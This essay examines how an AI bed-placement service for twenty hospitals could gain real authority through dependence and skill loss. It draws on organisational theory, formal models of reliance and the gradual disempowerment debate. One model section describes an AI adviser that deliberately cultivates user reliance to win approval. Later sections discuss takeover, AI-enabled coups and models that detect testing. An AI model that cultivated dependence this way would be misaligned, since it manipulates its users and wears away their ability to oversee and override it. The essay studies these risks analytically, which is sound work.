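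Aghion and Tirole admit that systematic evidence on real authority is hard to collect. They suggest counting how often superiors overrule agents, and correcting for proposals that agents never make because they expect to be overruled. The count needs a similar correction for a service that learns from rejected recommendations, since managers may rarely overrule it precisely because it has learned what they want. They also suggest finding out whom people lobby. If the head of surgery at one of the twenty hospitals used to lobby the health ministry about which wards stay open and now lobbies the operator's data team, that is good evidence of who decides.

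### Power from being hard to replace

Emerson's rule is that one party's power over another equals the other's dependence on it. The operator depends on the hospitals for fees and data, so they have power over it too. Each hospital supplies perhaps a twentieth of the operator's income but gets all its recommendations from the operator, which gives the operator the advantage over any single hospital. Together, however, the twenty hospitals supply all of the operator's income.

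Power in Emerson's sense can reach well beyond the matter that created it. He gives the example of someone drawn into crime by a person they depend on for love and respect. On his account, an operator that hospitals need for placements might also get its way on the length of contracts or access to staffing records. In Aghion and Tirole's model, by contrast, an agent has real authority only over choices the agent is informed about. Unlike the operator, a well-informed adviser can end up deciding without demanding anything.

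Emerson also explains how a group can limit such power. He calls power "authority" only when a group both backs and restricts it, so his term is narrower than real authority. A dean can make a lecturer hand in grades on time because the other lecturers support the demand. If the dean told the lecturer to polish the dean's car, they would take the lecturer's side. A duty manager who refuses a reasonable transfer may likewise hear complaints from nineteen neighbours who expect everyone to follow the service's advice. Their support makes that advice harder to refuse than the contract implies. The neighbours would presumably withdraw their support if the operator began telling hospitals which surgeons to hire.

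The sociologist Michel Crozier studied a French state tobacco monopoly where rules settled most things in advance, including promotion, which went by examination and then seniority. But rules could not prevent machines from breaking down. Only the maintenance workers could repair them, which gave those workers power far above their official rank. According to AcaWiki's *The bureaucratic phenomenon*, a summary of his 1964 book, people who control the remaining "zones of uncertainty" in such an organisation gain disproportionate power.

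The maintenance workers' power depended on how French factories organised repairs. Chatzis, in *Rationalizing maintenance activities within French industry during the Trente Glorieuses (1945-75)*, describes meetings of maintenance engineers in 1949 and 1950. The chief engineer of the consultancy that organised the meetings said that well-run American firms seemed to put 80% of their maintenance staff on prevention and 20% on repairs, while even the most progressive French firms did the reverse. French engineers had already recommended keeping a logbook of damage and repairs for each machine. Prevention makes breakdowns rarer, and a logbook lets others learn what the repairer knows, so both would have weakened the maintenance workers' position. Hospitals could similarly require the operator to record the reasons for each recommendation in a form that another supplier could use.

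The comparison with the service is limited. In Crozier's *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, members of an organisation are autonomous actors, each with a personal strategy. The maintenance workers could see that their knowledge was valuable and guard it. A program that ranks beds has no such strategy, though the people who run it may. The comparison is therefore more useful for understanding the operator's conduct than for understanding what happens when everyone at the operator simply does a good job.

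### Testing the sociologists' account

In *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations*, a short memoir from 1989, Hickson recalls finding Crozier's idea in a textbook footnote that announced the forthcoming book. He suggested to colleagues in Alberta that they develop and test the idea. *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power* (1971), by Hickson, Hinings and colleagues, sets out their theory of why some departments have more say than others. A department gains power when it copes with uncertainty for other departments, when they cannot easily replace it, and when it is central to their work. Centrality includes how many departments it deals with and how quickly the organisation's main work would suffer if the department stopped working.

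The hospital service could meet all these conditions. It copes with uncertainty by forecasting beds, and it is hard to replace if records travel only in its own format. It also deals with every hospital, and a failure causes trouble within minutes. But the hospitals' electricity company could more or less meet the conditions too, because the theory predicts how much power a department has but not which decisions that power covers. Aghion and Tirole's model fills that gap by tying real authority to what the agent knows.

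Hickson's team tested the theory on departments in small breweries and then in packaging factories, and he reports clear results. In their analysis, published in 1974, coping with uncertainty had the strongest connection with a department's power, followed in order by how quickly a stoppage there would hurt the organisation, how hard the department was to replace, and how many other departments it dealt with. Later results were more mixed. *The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power* (Saunders, 1990) used questionnaires and interviews with 54 administrators at five universities and found partial support for a modified version of the theory.

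Astley and Zajac (1990), in *Beyond Dyadic Exchange*, challenge the use of Emerson's two-party rule inside organisations. They find that a department's power comes from how the organisation divides its work, rather than from the balance of need between pairs of departments. This fits the hospitals quite well, since one hospital's need for the service depends on whether nineteen others use it.

Ran Lachman's 1989 study is more damaging to the theory. He measured departments' power and the conditions that should produce it twice, two years apart. Both times the two were correlated, as the theory predicts. But once he controlled for a department's initial power, changes in the conditions did not predict its later power. Past power was the best predictor. Lachman suggested that coping with uncertainty and being central might be signs of power rather than its causes.

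If he is right, the third step may sometimes run backwards. The health ministry might favour one operator, hospitals might send it all their bed data for that reason, and the operator might then become hard to replace. A survey in year six would find both dependence and authority, and researchers could easily mistake which came first. Only repeated measurements, starting before hospitals relied on the service, could show the order.

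All these tests also compare departments of people inside organisations, whereas the service is software supplied from outside. Direct evidence about AI is scarce. Only 14 of the 120 papers that Espinal Maya reviewed on AI and the design of work had any on who holds the authority to decide. The sociological studies make it plausible that an indispensable adviser gains influence, but they are weak evidence that dependence on the adviser is the cause.

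### Is the authority only on loan?

Someone could accept all this and still deny that the service has authority, because the duty manager can overrule it tonight and the twenty hospitals can jointly change its instructions. On this view, the hospitals have only lent the service whatever control it has, and can take it back when they like.

A manager may know enough to disagree with a subordinate and choose not to. Aghion and Tirole describe superiors who build a reputation for stepping in only on important matters, so that subordinates keep showing initiative on the rest. Such a superior could resume control at any time. From the outside, she looks much like a manager who approves a subordinate's choice of hospital because she has no idea what else to do, but only the informed manager could name the hospital she would have chosen instead.

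The uninformed manager's right to overrule is worth much less, though it may still be worth something. If some placements would do serious harm and the service can prove its proposal is not one of them, she can refuse to approve anything until she sees the proof, such as confirmation that a surgeon is on duty at the receiving hospital. Aghion and Tirole show that this works with facts the principal can verify at no cost. If the service gives her only a ranking, with no reasons she can check, she has nothing useful to demand.

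She also needs an alternative. A patient with a broken hip has to go somewhere, so she can say no only if she can find another bed or get another recommendation. Getting another recommendation may be harder than it looks when the service runs on a commercial AI model. Park compared versions of an openly available model before and after alignment training, the stage at which a vendor tunes a model towards chosen values such as safety and honesty. The trained version was much less able to change its recommendation, even when the circumstances gave it a legitimate reason to. Park tested business decisions, but the problem could also affect bed placements. A hospital might tell the model that tonight is an emergency and get the same answer. Its ability to refuse would then depend on how well its telephone desk could find another bed.

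Overruling a decision also has drawbacks, particularly once other people have acted on it. Aghion and Tirole consider a case in which the agent acts first and the principal may reverse the decision afterwards at a fixed cost. Suppose the manager loses 2 units by reversing a transfer once the ambulance has left. The better placement is worth 1 unit more to her on ordinary nights and 5 units more on a few bad nights. She will reverse the bad transfers and let the ordinary ones stand. For the individual decisions that matter most to her, the service therefore has authority only as long as she allows it. But if the service makes a thousand ordinary transfers that go against her interests, she loses 1,000 units in total, even though reversing any one of them would have left her worse off.

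She might do better to end the arrangement, whatever she would lose by leaving. Sometimes no single hospital can do even that. If a ward has too few patients because managers elsewhere approved transfers to other hospitals, the hospital that owns the ward has no decision it can overrule. Only the hospitals acting together, or a ministry with power over them, could change the pattern. They would have to notice it while the ward still had its nurses, and then agree which hospitals should send patients back.

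## Mathematical models of reliance that grows with use

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the duty manager decides each night how much to check, and checking is as easy in year six as in year one, so she could take back control whenever she wanted. The service can accumulate authority only if relying on it tonight changes what she is willing or able to do tomorrow. Three models published in 2026 include such a change. Two describe one person with one AI adviser, and the third describes a population whose members influence one another. None includes an employer, so they apply more directly to duty managers than to hospitals.

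### An adviser that can only talk

Some proposals for making powerful AI safe would confine it to answering questions, since people can always ignore an answer. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, objects that this is true of a single exchange but may stop being true over a long relationship. He tracks a person's reliance, ε, which is the share of her decisions in which she does what the adviser says instead of what she would otherwise have done. It changes after each round of advice:

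ε(t+1) = (1 − δ)ε(t) + η(1 − ε(t))

The term η measures how strongly a message builds reliance, for instance by flattering the reader, and δ measures how quickly reliance fades. Reliance grows more slowly as ε rises because the reader has less independence left to lose.

Suppose η is 0.1 and δ is 0.02. Starting from zero, reliance is 0.10 after one round, 0.19 after two and about 0.60 after ten. It levels off at η/(η + δ), or 0.83, where each round adds as much reliance as fades. Reliance falls much more slowly than it rises. If the messages stopped building dependence after the tenth round, reliance would take another 34 rounds to fall to 0.30, a level it had passed by round four.

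Oberman defines a person's power as what she can still guarantee for herself, whatever the adviser says. Suppose the manager's own placements are worth 1 a night and the worst possible placements are worth 0. With reliance at 0.60, the worst possible advice would leave her with an average of 0.40. A service that always recommended exactly what she would have chosen would do her no harm, but she could still guarantee only 0.40, because she would not resist if the advice changed. By this measure, she can lose power to a service that has never prevailed over her, and that loss would not show up in a count of whose choice wins when the two disagree.

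The 0.40 figure is probably too low for mistakes that show up quickly. In the model, reliance depends on how the messages encourage it, not on whether the advice is good. Oberman assumes this because he wants guarantees that hold in the worst case. A real manager whose patients kept arriving at full wards would start phoning again within days. The assumption is more realistic for harm that nobody can trace to a particular recommendation, such as a slow shift of patients away from one hospital.

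### Why an adviser would cultivate reliance

Reliance grows only if something keeps η above zero, which in Oberman's model is a reward for approval. People who already rely on an adviser second-guess it less, so they rate the same answer more highly. Each round, the adviser can give its most helpful answer or a slightly less helpful one that builds dependence. The less helpful answer loses some approval in that round but gains a little in every later one.

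Let c be the approval lost, *a* the extra approval that full reliance would bring, and γ the adviser's patience, meaning the weight it puts on the next round compared with this one. Starting from no reliance, cultivating it pays only if

γ > c / (aη + c(1 − δ))

In Oberman's main example, c is 0.1, *a* is 1, η is 0.01 and reliance does not fade, so the threshold is 0.909. An adviser with a γ of 0.95 is patient enough to cultivate reliance. It gives up 0.1 once and gains 0.01 in every later round. Those rounds have a combined weight of 19, so the gain is worth 0.19. In an open-ended relationship, the adviser would cultivate reliance for 64 rounds and stop when reliance reached about 0.47, because too little independence would remain for another round of cultivation to gain back the 0.1 given up.

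Suppose that a reset returns reliance to zero after a fixed number of rounds. In a session of 15 rounds, only 14 rounds follow the first message. Their combined weight is 9.7, so the gain is 0.097, just under the 0.1 needed to break even, and the best policy is never to cultivate reliance. With 16 rounds, the gain rises to 0.102, and cultivating reliance becomes worthwhile.

Adding a sixteenth round to a session abruptly changes the adviser's incentive but does little immediate harm. In a 16-round session, the adviser cultivates reliance only in the first round, and reliance reaches 1%. In a 30-round session, the adviser would cultivate it in the first twelve rounds, and reliance would reach 11%.

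An operator that tuned the hospital service's software to get high ratings from duty managers could unintentionally create an incentive for it to please them, even though the software does not want approval in any ordinary sense. Six years of nightly recommendations also amount to a very long session. The incentive would be much weaker if the operator tuned the software only to reduce waiting times.

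### What a cap or a reset can do

A regulator might check before launch that managers ignore most of the service's advice. Oberman proves that such a check cannot limit the eventual loss, because it measures reliance only once, and reliance then changes over the course of the relationship. He finds that two other safeguards partly work.

A cap is a limit on reliance that the conversation cannot change. If a hospital required managers to make 70% of placements on their own judgement, the most they could lose to bad advice in the simple example would be 0.30 a night, however long the service ran. There would still be an incentive to build reliance while it was below the cap.

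By contrast, a reset removes the incentive if sessions are short enough, but it doesn't limit how far reliance can rise within a session. A user who trusts the adviser from the start may follow most of its advice anyway. The safe session length depends heavily on how persuasive the adviser is. If η were 0.1 instead of 0.01 in the example above, sessions could last no more than two rounds.

Oberman describes the reset as a memory wipe, and the model assumes that it restores the *person's* reliance to its starting level. But a duty manager would keep her habits after the software's memory was cleared. The nearest equivalent to the model's reset in a hospital would be a few months without the service, or a new manager who had never used it.

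Neither safeguard recovers what the person has already lost. In Oberman's example, a good state of affairs can turn permanently bad. If a cap holds reliance at 5% and the adviser pushes towards the bad state in every round, the good state has about a 10% chance of surviving 45 rounds. A closed hospital ward is a fair example of a lasting loss, since its nurses do not return just because a manager starts thinking for herself again. Both safeguards also restrict helpful advice. Oberman also doubts that a cap set by an institution would stay independent of the adviser, because the people enforcing it would be using the adviser themselves.

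His model leaves out skill. He notes that people get worse at unaided work when they stop doing it, even if the adviser has no incentive to make that happen, and that neither a cap nor a reset addresses this.

### Skill and delegation together

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model this loss of skill. A person delegates a share *d* of her tasks to an AI and does the rest herself. Her skill is *s* and the AI's is *A*, both between 0 and 1. They change at these rates:

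rate of change of s = s(1 − s)[(1 − d)(1 − s) − Δds]

rate of change of d = κd(1 − d)[(1 − s)² − (1 − A)²]

In the first equation, a person's skill rises when she does tasks herself and falls when she delegates them, and Δ sets the strength of the decay. In the second, she delegates more whenever her expected loss from errors, (1 − s)², is larger than the AI's. The constant κ sets how fast she adjusts how much she delegates.

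If she always delegated the same share of her tasks, her skill would settle at a single level. With Δ at 2, delegating a third of them would leave her with a skill of 0.5. If she adjusts that share according to results, there are two stable outcomes. She ends up either fully skilled and delegating nothing, or with no skill and delegating everything.

A saddle point lies between these outcomes. Skill and delegation would stay there if nothing disturbed them, but a small push can send them towards either outcome. At the saddle point, skill equals the AI's skill and delegation equals (1 − A)/(1 − A + ΔA). For an AI skill of 0.5 and a decay of 2, that means a skill of 0.5 and a delegation of 0.33. A manager with a skill of 0.5 who starts by delegating 30% of placements will eventually do them all herself. If she starts at 37%, she will eventually be unable to do any, even though she follows the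 same sensible-looking rule of favouring whatever has worked better.

Better AI enlarges the region that leads to low skill. With an AI skill of 0.8, the saddle moves to a skill of 0.8 and a delegation of 0.11. The manager with a skill of 0.5, who could safely delegate anything under 33% before, must now start below 11%, possibly well below. A stronger AI keeps outperforming her until she is much more skilled, and she gets less practice in the meantime. It can also hide the problem for longer, because her results may stay better than they would be without it.

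A hospital could also cap delegation. In these equations, if the cap is firm and below the saddle's level, any manager with some skill eventually overtakes the AI and then stops delegating by choice. But the cap has to be lower for a more skilled AI, which is also more attractive to delegate to. It has to be under 33% for an AI skill of 0.5, under 11% for 0.8 and under 3% for 0.95.

Huang and Vishnoi also consider adding a penalty to each delegated task, to represent the future value of practice. With a penalty of 0.21, people would delegate no more to an AI with a skill of 0.8 than to one with a skill of 0.5. In another variation, people can learn by studying the AI's answers. Both outcomes are still possible, but the worse one is milder. If studying the answers had as strong an effect as disuse, a person who delegated everything would remain half as skilled as the AI.

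The model may make low skill look worse than it is, because it assumes that anyone who keeps practising eventually becomes perfect, and so better than the AI. If the service places patients better than the manager ever could, patients do best when she follows it. Her lost skill then matters only when the service fails or when she needs to judge its advice. But those cases are enough to weaken, every year, the objection that the service's authority can be taken back.

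### Whether lost skill comes back

Three engineers in South Korea, Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, make a stronger claim, that skill may fail to return even after the AI is gone. Their equation for skill, with the letters changed to match those above, is

rate of change of s = r(s + 0.01)(1 − s)(1 − d) − fsd

where r is the rate of learning and f the rate of forgetting. The difference from ordinary forgetting is in the first term. People learn by building on what they already know, so someone with almost no skill learns very slowly at first. The 0.01 represents what training can give a person who starts from nothing. Delegation increases when the AI is better than the person, as in Huang and Vishnoi's model, and also when other people delegate more.

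Park and colleagues simulated 100 people under these rules, with the AI unavailable 5% of the time. The people's average skill stayed above 0.80 as long as the AI's skill was below 0.80. It fell to 0.59 when the AI's skill was 0.85, and to 0.16 when it was 0.90. They named the effect after a paradox in ecology, in which increasing the food supply of a prey species can destabilise both predator and prey populations.

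The paper's equation doesn't support its claim that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. With delegation at zero and the baseline learning rate of 0.05, a person with no skill reaches half of full skill in about 92 units of time. The supplement puts this at roughly 2,000, while the sensitivity analysis gives a recovery time of 77.8. Recovery also takes only slightly longer than loss. At the baseline rate of forgetting, full delegation takes about 154 units to reduce skill from 100% to 1%, and full practice takes about 182 to bring it from zero to 99%.

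Recovery could still be too slow to help a hospital. If a unit is a week, 92 units is a year and nine months. A manager who had lost all her skill would have regained less than 3% of it after six months without the service, so a hospital that left for a trial period would see almost no improvement before deciding whether to go back.

In the model, a person has no reason to practise while the AI is available and better than she is, so she keeps delegating nearly all her tasks and her skill stays near zero. Regular interruptions help by forcing her to practise. With an AI skill of 0.9, making the AI unavailable a quarter of the time raised average skill from 0.13 to 0.35. In a separate set of simulations, requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks unaided raised average skill from 0.16 to 0.31, and requiring two fifths raised it to 0.53. By these figures, occasional drills would preserve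 very little skill.

### What the models assume and what they derive

| | Oberman | Huang and Vishnoi | Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What increases reliance | Messages that build dependence, whether or not the advice is good | AI that does better than the person | AI that does better than the person, and other people's use of it |
| What happens to skill | Left out | Practice builds it and delegation erodes it | The same, but low skill also slows learning |
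| Incentive for the adviser | Needed to explain why it cultivates reliance | Not needed | Not needed |
| What the model derives | How patient an adviser must be before cultivation pays | Two stable outcomes, with better AI favouring low skill | A sharp drop in skill as AI nears human level |

In all three models, reliance grows over time because the equations are written so that using the adviser makes further use more likely. The models add detail about how reliance grows, including levels at which it stops growing and thresholds beyond which it grows unchecked. In Oberman's model, reliance levels off below 100% whenever some of it fades, while the models with skill loss can end in complete dependence.

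The people in these models also never look ahead. Huang and Vishnoi's learner compares this week's results and ignores what delegation will do to her skill next year. Oberman's user does not choose her level of reliance. A manager who foresaw the loss of skill might practise on quiet nights, even if it meant slightly worse placements, and that would remove much of the danger. But if she cares mainly about tonight's patients, or expects the service always to be there, she may give up the skill knowingly, which is harder to call a mistake.

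The thresholds would be alarming if they applied directly to current AI. Park and colleagues divide AI models' scores on four professional benchmarks by those of human experts. GPT-4, released in March 2023, averages 0.86, already above their threshold of about 0.85. In both mathematical models that include skill loss, dependence is the only stable outcome if an AI is as good as the best possible human. But high benchmark scores don't mean that an AI can do the whole of a job, and Park and colleagues treat the scores as upper limits.

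### How far data support them

Oberman does not fit his model to data. Huang and Vishnoi describe theirs as an account of qualitative patterns and illustrate it with a synthetic example. They explain that researchers could test it by recording what share of tasks people delegate, giving them occasional tasks without AI, and checking whether those who start on opposite sides of the predicted boundary diverge. A hospital could do this by having each manager place a few patients a month unaided.

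Park and colleagues go furthest, fitting a rate of forgetting to each of four studies of skill loss, in students, endoscopists, satnav users and pilots. Each study supplies one measurement, and one adjustable rate can always match one measurement, so these fits cannot show that the model is right.

Their larger test uses 102 average mathematics scores from PISA, the international survey of 15-year-olds, across 15 countries. With three adjustable numbers, the model accounts for 95% of the variation in scores. But the technology in this test is the internet, and almost all the scores predate chatbots. Other causes are likely too. The average across the richer countries that run the survey fell by 11 points between 2003 and 2018, then by another 17 between 2018 and 2022, when the pandemic closed schools. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot establish a cause, and that the evidence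 supports their rates of decay but not their threshold or two stable states.

### From one manager to twenty hospitals

Institutions have options that the individuals in these equations lack. A hospital can hire someone who still knows how to place patients by telephone, train its existing staff, or keep a small desk in reserve, so it may be able to regain the skill even if every current manager has lost it. In Park and colleagues' equation, this amounts to raising the 0.01. Raising it to 0.25 cuts the recovery time from 77.8 units to 28. A model of institutions would have to include these choices, as well as how people copy one another, change jobs and teach newcomers.

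*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) simulates thousands of people who imitate more successful peers. If unaided expert work is worth 1, a population of experts takes up AI only when AI-assisted work is worth more than 1. Once people have lost their skill, they return to unaided work only if AI-assisted work is worth less than about 0.32, because anyone who tries working alone starts out badly and attracts no imitators. Between these two values, people keep working the way they already do. If people relearn twice as fast, the threshold for returning rises to 0.49. The speed of forgetting does not affect this threshold, but faster forgetting makes a population easier to tip into dependence.

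A temporary advantage can be enough to trap such a population. Lambiotte temporarily raises the worth of AI-assisted work from 0.6 to 1.2. If the increase lasts for about 16 rounds in which people reconsider their choice, most keep using AI after it ends. If people reconsider weekly, that is about four months, much shorter than the free first year an operator might offer.

Who holds the remaining skill also matters. In one set of simulations, 70% of people began as AI users. Skill held by people still working without AI contributed about three times as much to a return to unaided work as the same amount held by AI users, whose skill was fading. For the region, this suggests that one hospital that uses its telephone desk every day is a better reserve than the same knowledge spread among managers who never use it.

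Unlike Lambiotte's model, *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) includes employers who decide how much skill to keep. A firm can give work to its staff even though AI would do it better, so that they can take over when the AI fails. If staff cannot leave, the firm gives the most practice to its least skilled workers, who have the most to learn. If staff can leave, they take their skill with them, so the firm invests less in practice unless workers care strongly about what a job will teach them. In that case, offering practice helps it attract good staff. This model has not been fitted to data either, but it suggests that a hospital's reserve of skill depends on the job market as well as on the hospital's foresight.

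Hiring also works only while somebody has the skill. *The Capability Transfer* (2026), a model of a firm with senior and junior staff, quotes a warning from the researchers Caosun and Aral that once experienced practitioners lose their skills, too few remain to train the next generation. One hospital that gave up its telephone desk could recruit from a neighbour, but if all twenty gave up their desks in the same few years, there would be nobody nearby to recruit.

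## The gradual disempowerment argument and its critics

In the models of reliance and skill, people lose control because they come to need a system. A better-known argument about AI is that people could lose control because institutions stop needing them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that many small advances in AI could permanently end human influence over the economy, culture and the state without a sudden takeover.

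### Six claims

80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile of the problem by an organisation that gives career advice, divides the argument into six claims. In slightly different words, they are:

1. Economies, governments and other large social systems serve human interests fairly well.
2. Voting, consumer spending and the need for human labour and thinking all help to keep them that way.
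3. Systems that replace human labour and thinking with AI will serve people less well.
4. AI may win important roles partly because it pursues its instructions more ruthlessly, which would make the systems serve people even worse.
5. When one system stops serving people, others become more likely to do the same.
6. People could therefore lose their influence permanently and, in the extreme case, die out.

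This argument depends mostly on the need for human labour. Votes and purchases influence a government or a firm only when people use them well. But a government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has a reason to keep them healthy and educated even if it ignores their votes.

Firms make what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI replaces most workers, wages become a smaller share of income and firms have less reason to care what workers want. Economists would answer that people can always find work at some wage, because it pays to leave them the tasks where the machine's advantage is smallest. In an interview that 80,000 Hours published in January 2026, David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of the paper, accepts this in principle but doubts that it holds once the trouble of employing a person outweighs the value of their work. For example, if someone's work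 is worth €15 an hour to a firm but supervising it and correcting the mistakes costs €20, the firm would lose money even if that person worked for nothing.

Duvenaud thinks competition would push even reluctant employers to automate. If machines performed surgery more safely than people, a hospital that kept its human surgeons out of loyalty would seem to be risking patients' lives.

He explains the good treatment of citizens in Western states over the last two or three centuries in a similar way. States needed their people, and freedom and private property turned out to be the best way to produce growth. A government funded by automated firms and defended by automated forces would not have that reason to treat its citizens well. Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states, which get their income from oil or other resources and depend less on taxing their citizens.

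Culture is the hardest part of the argument to grasp. Until now, ideas have needed people to spread them, so a way of life that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. Duvenaud's example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that rejected violence and sex. AI systems could create ideas and pass them to one another without any person having to live by them. He already sees a milder problem in clickbait, which its makers know is poor and its viewers regret watching. Giving every video-maker an obedient AI would not help, because anyone who made something better would still lose viewers.

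Trouble in one of these areas can spread to the others, because economic power shapes politics and culture, and cultural change affects how people vote and spend. For instance, AI companies that earned most of a country's income might lobby for a law that let AI systems sign contracts without human approval. Voters who spent their evenings talking to AI companions might see nothing wrong with the law, and once passed, it would put more people out of work.

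Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people's share of influence shrinks even if they live better than ever. If the economy grew a hundredfold while people's share of its income fell from 100% to 5%, they would be five times richer but have little say over what it produced. In the absolute kind, people can no longer secure even their basic needs. Duvenaud imagines a long, comfortable period of relative disempowerment that ends when land or energy runs short, when an acre that houses one family might look like a waste of resources. The hospital example involves at most the relative kind, since patients could be treated faster while the region lost its say over which wards stay open.

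### Earlier versions and the international report

Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes AI that gets steadily better at achieving what people can measure, such as profits or reported satisfaction, until people can no longer steer it towards what they wanted. In 2021, Andrew Critch added a scenario in which automated companies trade mostly with one another and slowly use up resources that people need, although no company intends harm.

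Atoosa Kasirzadeh published an account of "accumulative" risk in 2025. As Jedlička (2026) summarises it in *Why do we need social singularity?*, harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption gradually weaken society until they combine to cause its collapse. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario doesn't require a collapse and could end with an economy that runs extremely well but no longer for people.

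The second International AI Safety Report, written by over 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, appeared in February 2026. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes that it summarises evidence and makes no specific policy recommendations. According to AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the report lists loss of control and risks to human autonomy separately. The entry on loss of control covers models that can tell when they are being tested, and states that systems at the time lacked the abilities needed for a complete loss of control. The entry on autonomy covers evidence that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking and make people too ready to accept a machine's answer. According to heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the report classes threats to autonomy as a systemic risk,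 together with effects on jobs.

Gradual disempowerment fits neither entry well, because people would lose control through ordinary reliance on AI. The first report, from January 2025, had a closer category, "passive" loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions to AI and stop overseeing them properly.

### Needing the system, or not being needed

If one party's power equals the other's dependence, as Emerson holds, then an operator's advantage over the people its service affects has two parts. It grows when they need the service more, and it also grows when the operator and its customers need them less. The claim about joined-up data concerns the first change and gradual disempowerment the second. Either can happen alone:

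| | Institutions still need people's work | Institutions no longer need it |
|---|---|---|
| **Users could easily replace the system** | A choice of weather forecasts | Hospitals replace their planners with AI from competing suppliers |
| **Users could not easily replace the system** | The hospital service in year six | One service runs transfers and wards with hardly any staff |

In year six of the hospital example, the hospitals cannot easily leave the service, but nurses and surgeons could still halt hospital care across the region by refusing to work. If the hospitals instead replaced their planners with interchangeable AI models from competing suppliers, the planners would lose their influence even though no supplier had gained power over the hospitals.

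Each change can also lead to the other. Before the service existed, only the duty managers knew whom to ring for a bed. If all twenty had refused to work one Saturday night, transfers would have stopped and the health ministry would have had to listen. Once the bed lists are linked, the service could send its recommendations straight to the ambulance crews, so the managers' refusal would matter much less. Conversely, a hospital that dismisses its planners will soon be unable to do without the software that replaced them.

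The two arguments need different evidence. Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on AI that can replace people in most of the work that matters, whereas the hospital service needs little more than reliable bed lists and a decent forecast. Proof that such services gain authority would not show that humanity is losing control of its future. And a region could become unable to run its hospitals without one particular operator even if AI never replaced most workers.

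### Who ends up in control

When people lose influence, it may pass to AI systems, to the people who run them, or to nobody at all.

In *The Authority Resolution Framework*, Shariff (2026) argues that control passes to whoever designs and configures the AI. The argument borrows the sociologist Max Weber's distinction between the right to give an order and the probability that others will obey it. In human organisations the two diverge whether or not anyone intends it. An AI agent has no interest in gathering authority for itself, and Shariff thinks this makes it "a perfect instrument" for those who set its goal, its permitted actions and the records it uses to check whether it may act.

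In the hospital example, this could be a small team at the operator that decides how heavily the service weighs travel distance. Shariff recommends keeping a record of who holds such powers and having someone outside the technology department audit them. The proposal is untested, and the reasoning holds only while the AI does what its designers configured it to do. If training gave a model aims nobody chose, control could pass partly to the AI, which is the more familiar fear about AI takeover.

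In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine reach a similar conclusion about whole societies. They compare AI to oil in countries whose rulers live off exports and neglect their people because the income does not depend on a healthy or educated population. They argue that the companies and governments that profit from AI would have less reason to invest in everyone else, so people would still be in control, but far fewer of them.

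Kulveit and colleagues also take seriously the possibility that nobody is in control. Suppose four competing services each advise five of the twenty hospitals, and hospitals choose between them by average waiting time. One operator decides to keep patients closer to home, which adds half an hour to the average wait, and four of its five hospitals leave for its competitors. The operator could change its own advice, but nineteen hospitals still follow the old pattern. If one operator had advised all twenty hospitals, the same change would have altered placements across the region, at least until the hospitals agreed on a replacement.

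Breaking up a monopoly could therefore take control from the operator without returning it to the hospitals. The hospitals could still recover it through a common rule. If the health ministry required all four services to give travel distance the same minimum weight, no operator would lose customers by complying. "Nobody" is the right answer only where no authority can impose such a rule, or where that authority faces the same competitive pressure as those it regulates. Duvenaud thinks national governments will face that pressure, and that any party in office will have to disempower its own population to keep up with other countries.

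Tom Davidson and colleagues examine deliberate seizures of power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A coup normally needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse. A leader whose forces consisted of AI systems loyal only to that leader would not need their cooperation. Duvenaud points out that today, if somebody announces on the radio that they are the new president, people can ring soldiers they know and ask whether it is true. With an automated army, the public might have no way to find out who was in charge except by seeing whom the army attacked.

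Such a coup falls outside the claim about joined-up data, but gradual change could create the conditions for one. Duvenaud's best guess is that people's ties to the state will weaken gradually and that a coup or some other fast takeover will follow. In a discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong, one critic argues that power is more likely to become concentrated among a few people than to be lost by everybody. A co-author of the paper agrees that it says too little about how gradual disempowerment relates to takeover, and is interested in gradual disempowerment partly because it could make a takeover more likely.

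### Do institutions serve people now?

Critics have challenged nearly every step of the argument, beginning with its description of the present. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Kulveit and colleagues barely defend their claim that social systems are "fairly aligned" with what people want. It cites a 2014 study in which the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page analysed 1,779 US policy questions and found that when most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interest groups, the citizens generally lost. The essay also reports that the share of American adults in the lowest bands of a literacy survey rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023.

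The paper already addresses part of this in a footnote, which explains that the systems need not be just or fully satisfy people, and that the aim is to show how AI threatens whatever alignment exists. Duvenaud goes further and says people already have very little control over their states. This makes his argument more consistent, since he thinks citizens have done well mainly because states needed them, and only secondarily because they could vote.

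The danger therefore remains despite the objection, and the essay itself concludes that weakened institutions would make people depend on AI faster. But the objection makes the argument harder to test. If literacy and responsiveness to voters were declining before capable AI arrived, a further decline in the 2030s could not by itself count as evidence that AI was the cause. Researchers would need to show that the decline was faster in the places or institutions that had replaced more people with AI.

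### Owners and voters

Many people first respond that humans will own the AI, so they would receive its profits and could spend them as they liked. The LessWrong critic compares this with shareholders today, who often don't know what their companies are doing but still receive the profits. On this view, companies run entirely by AI would make their owners rich, and the owners would lose out only if something else went wrong.

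Duvenaud replies that ownership is fragile when the owner contributes nothing and does not understand the business. His example is the English aristocracy, which owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new wealth. As he understands it, aristocrats ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms while the country became much richer. Kings who once held absolute power also became figureheads. He admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people could not keep collecting a small share of the income forever.

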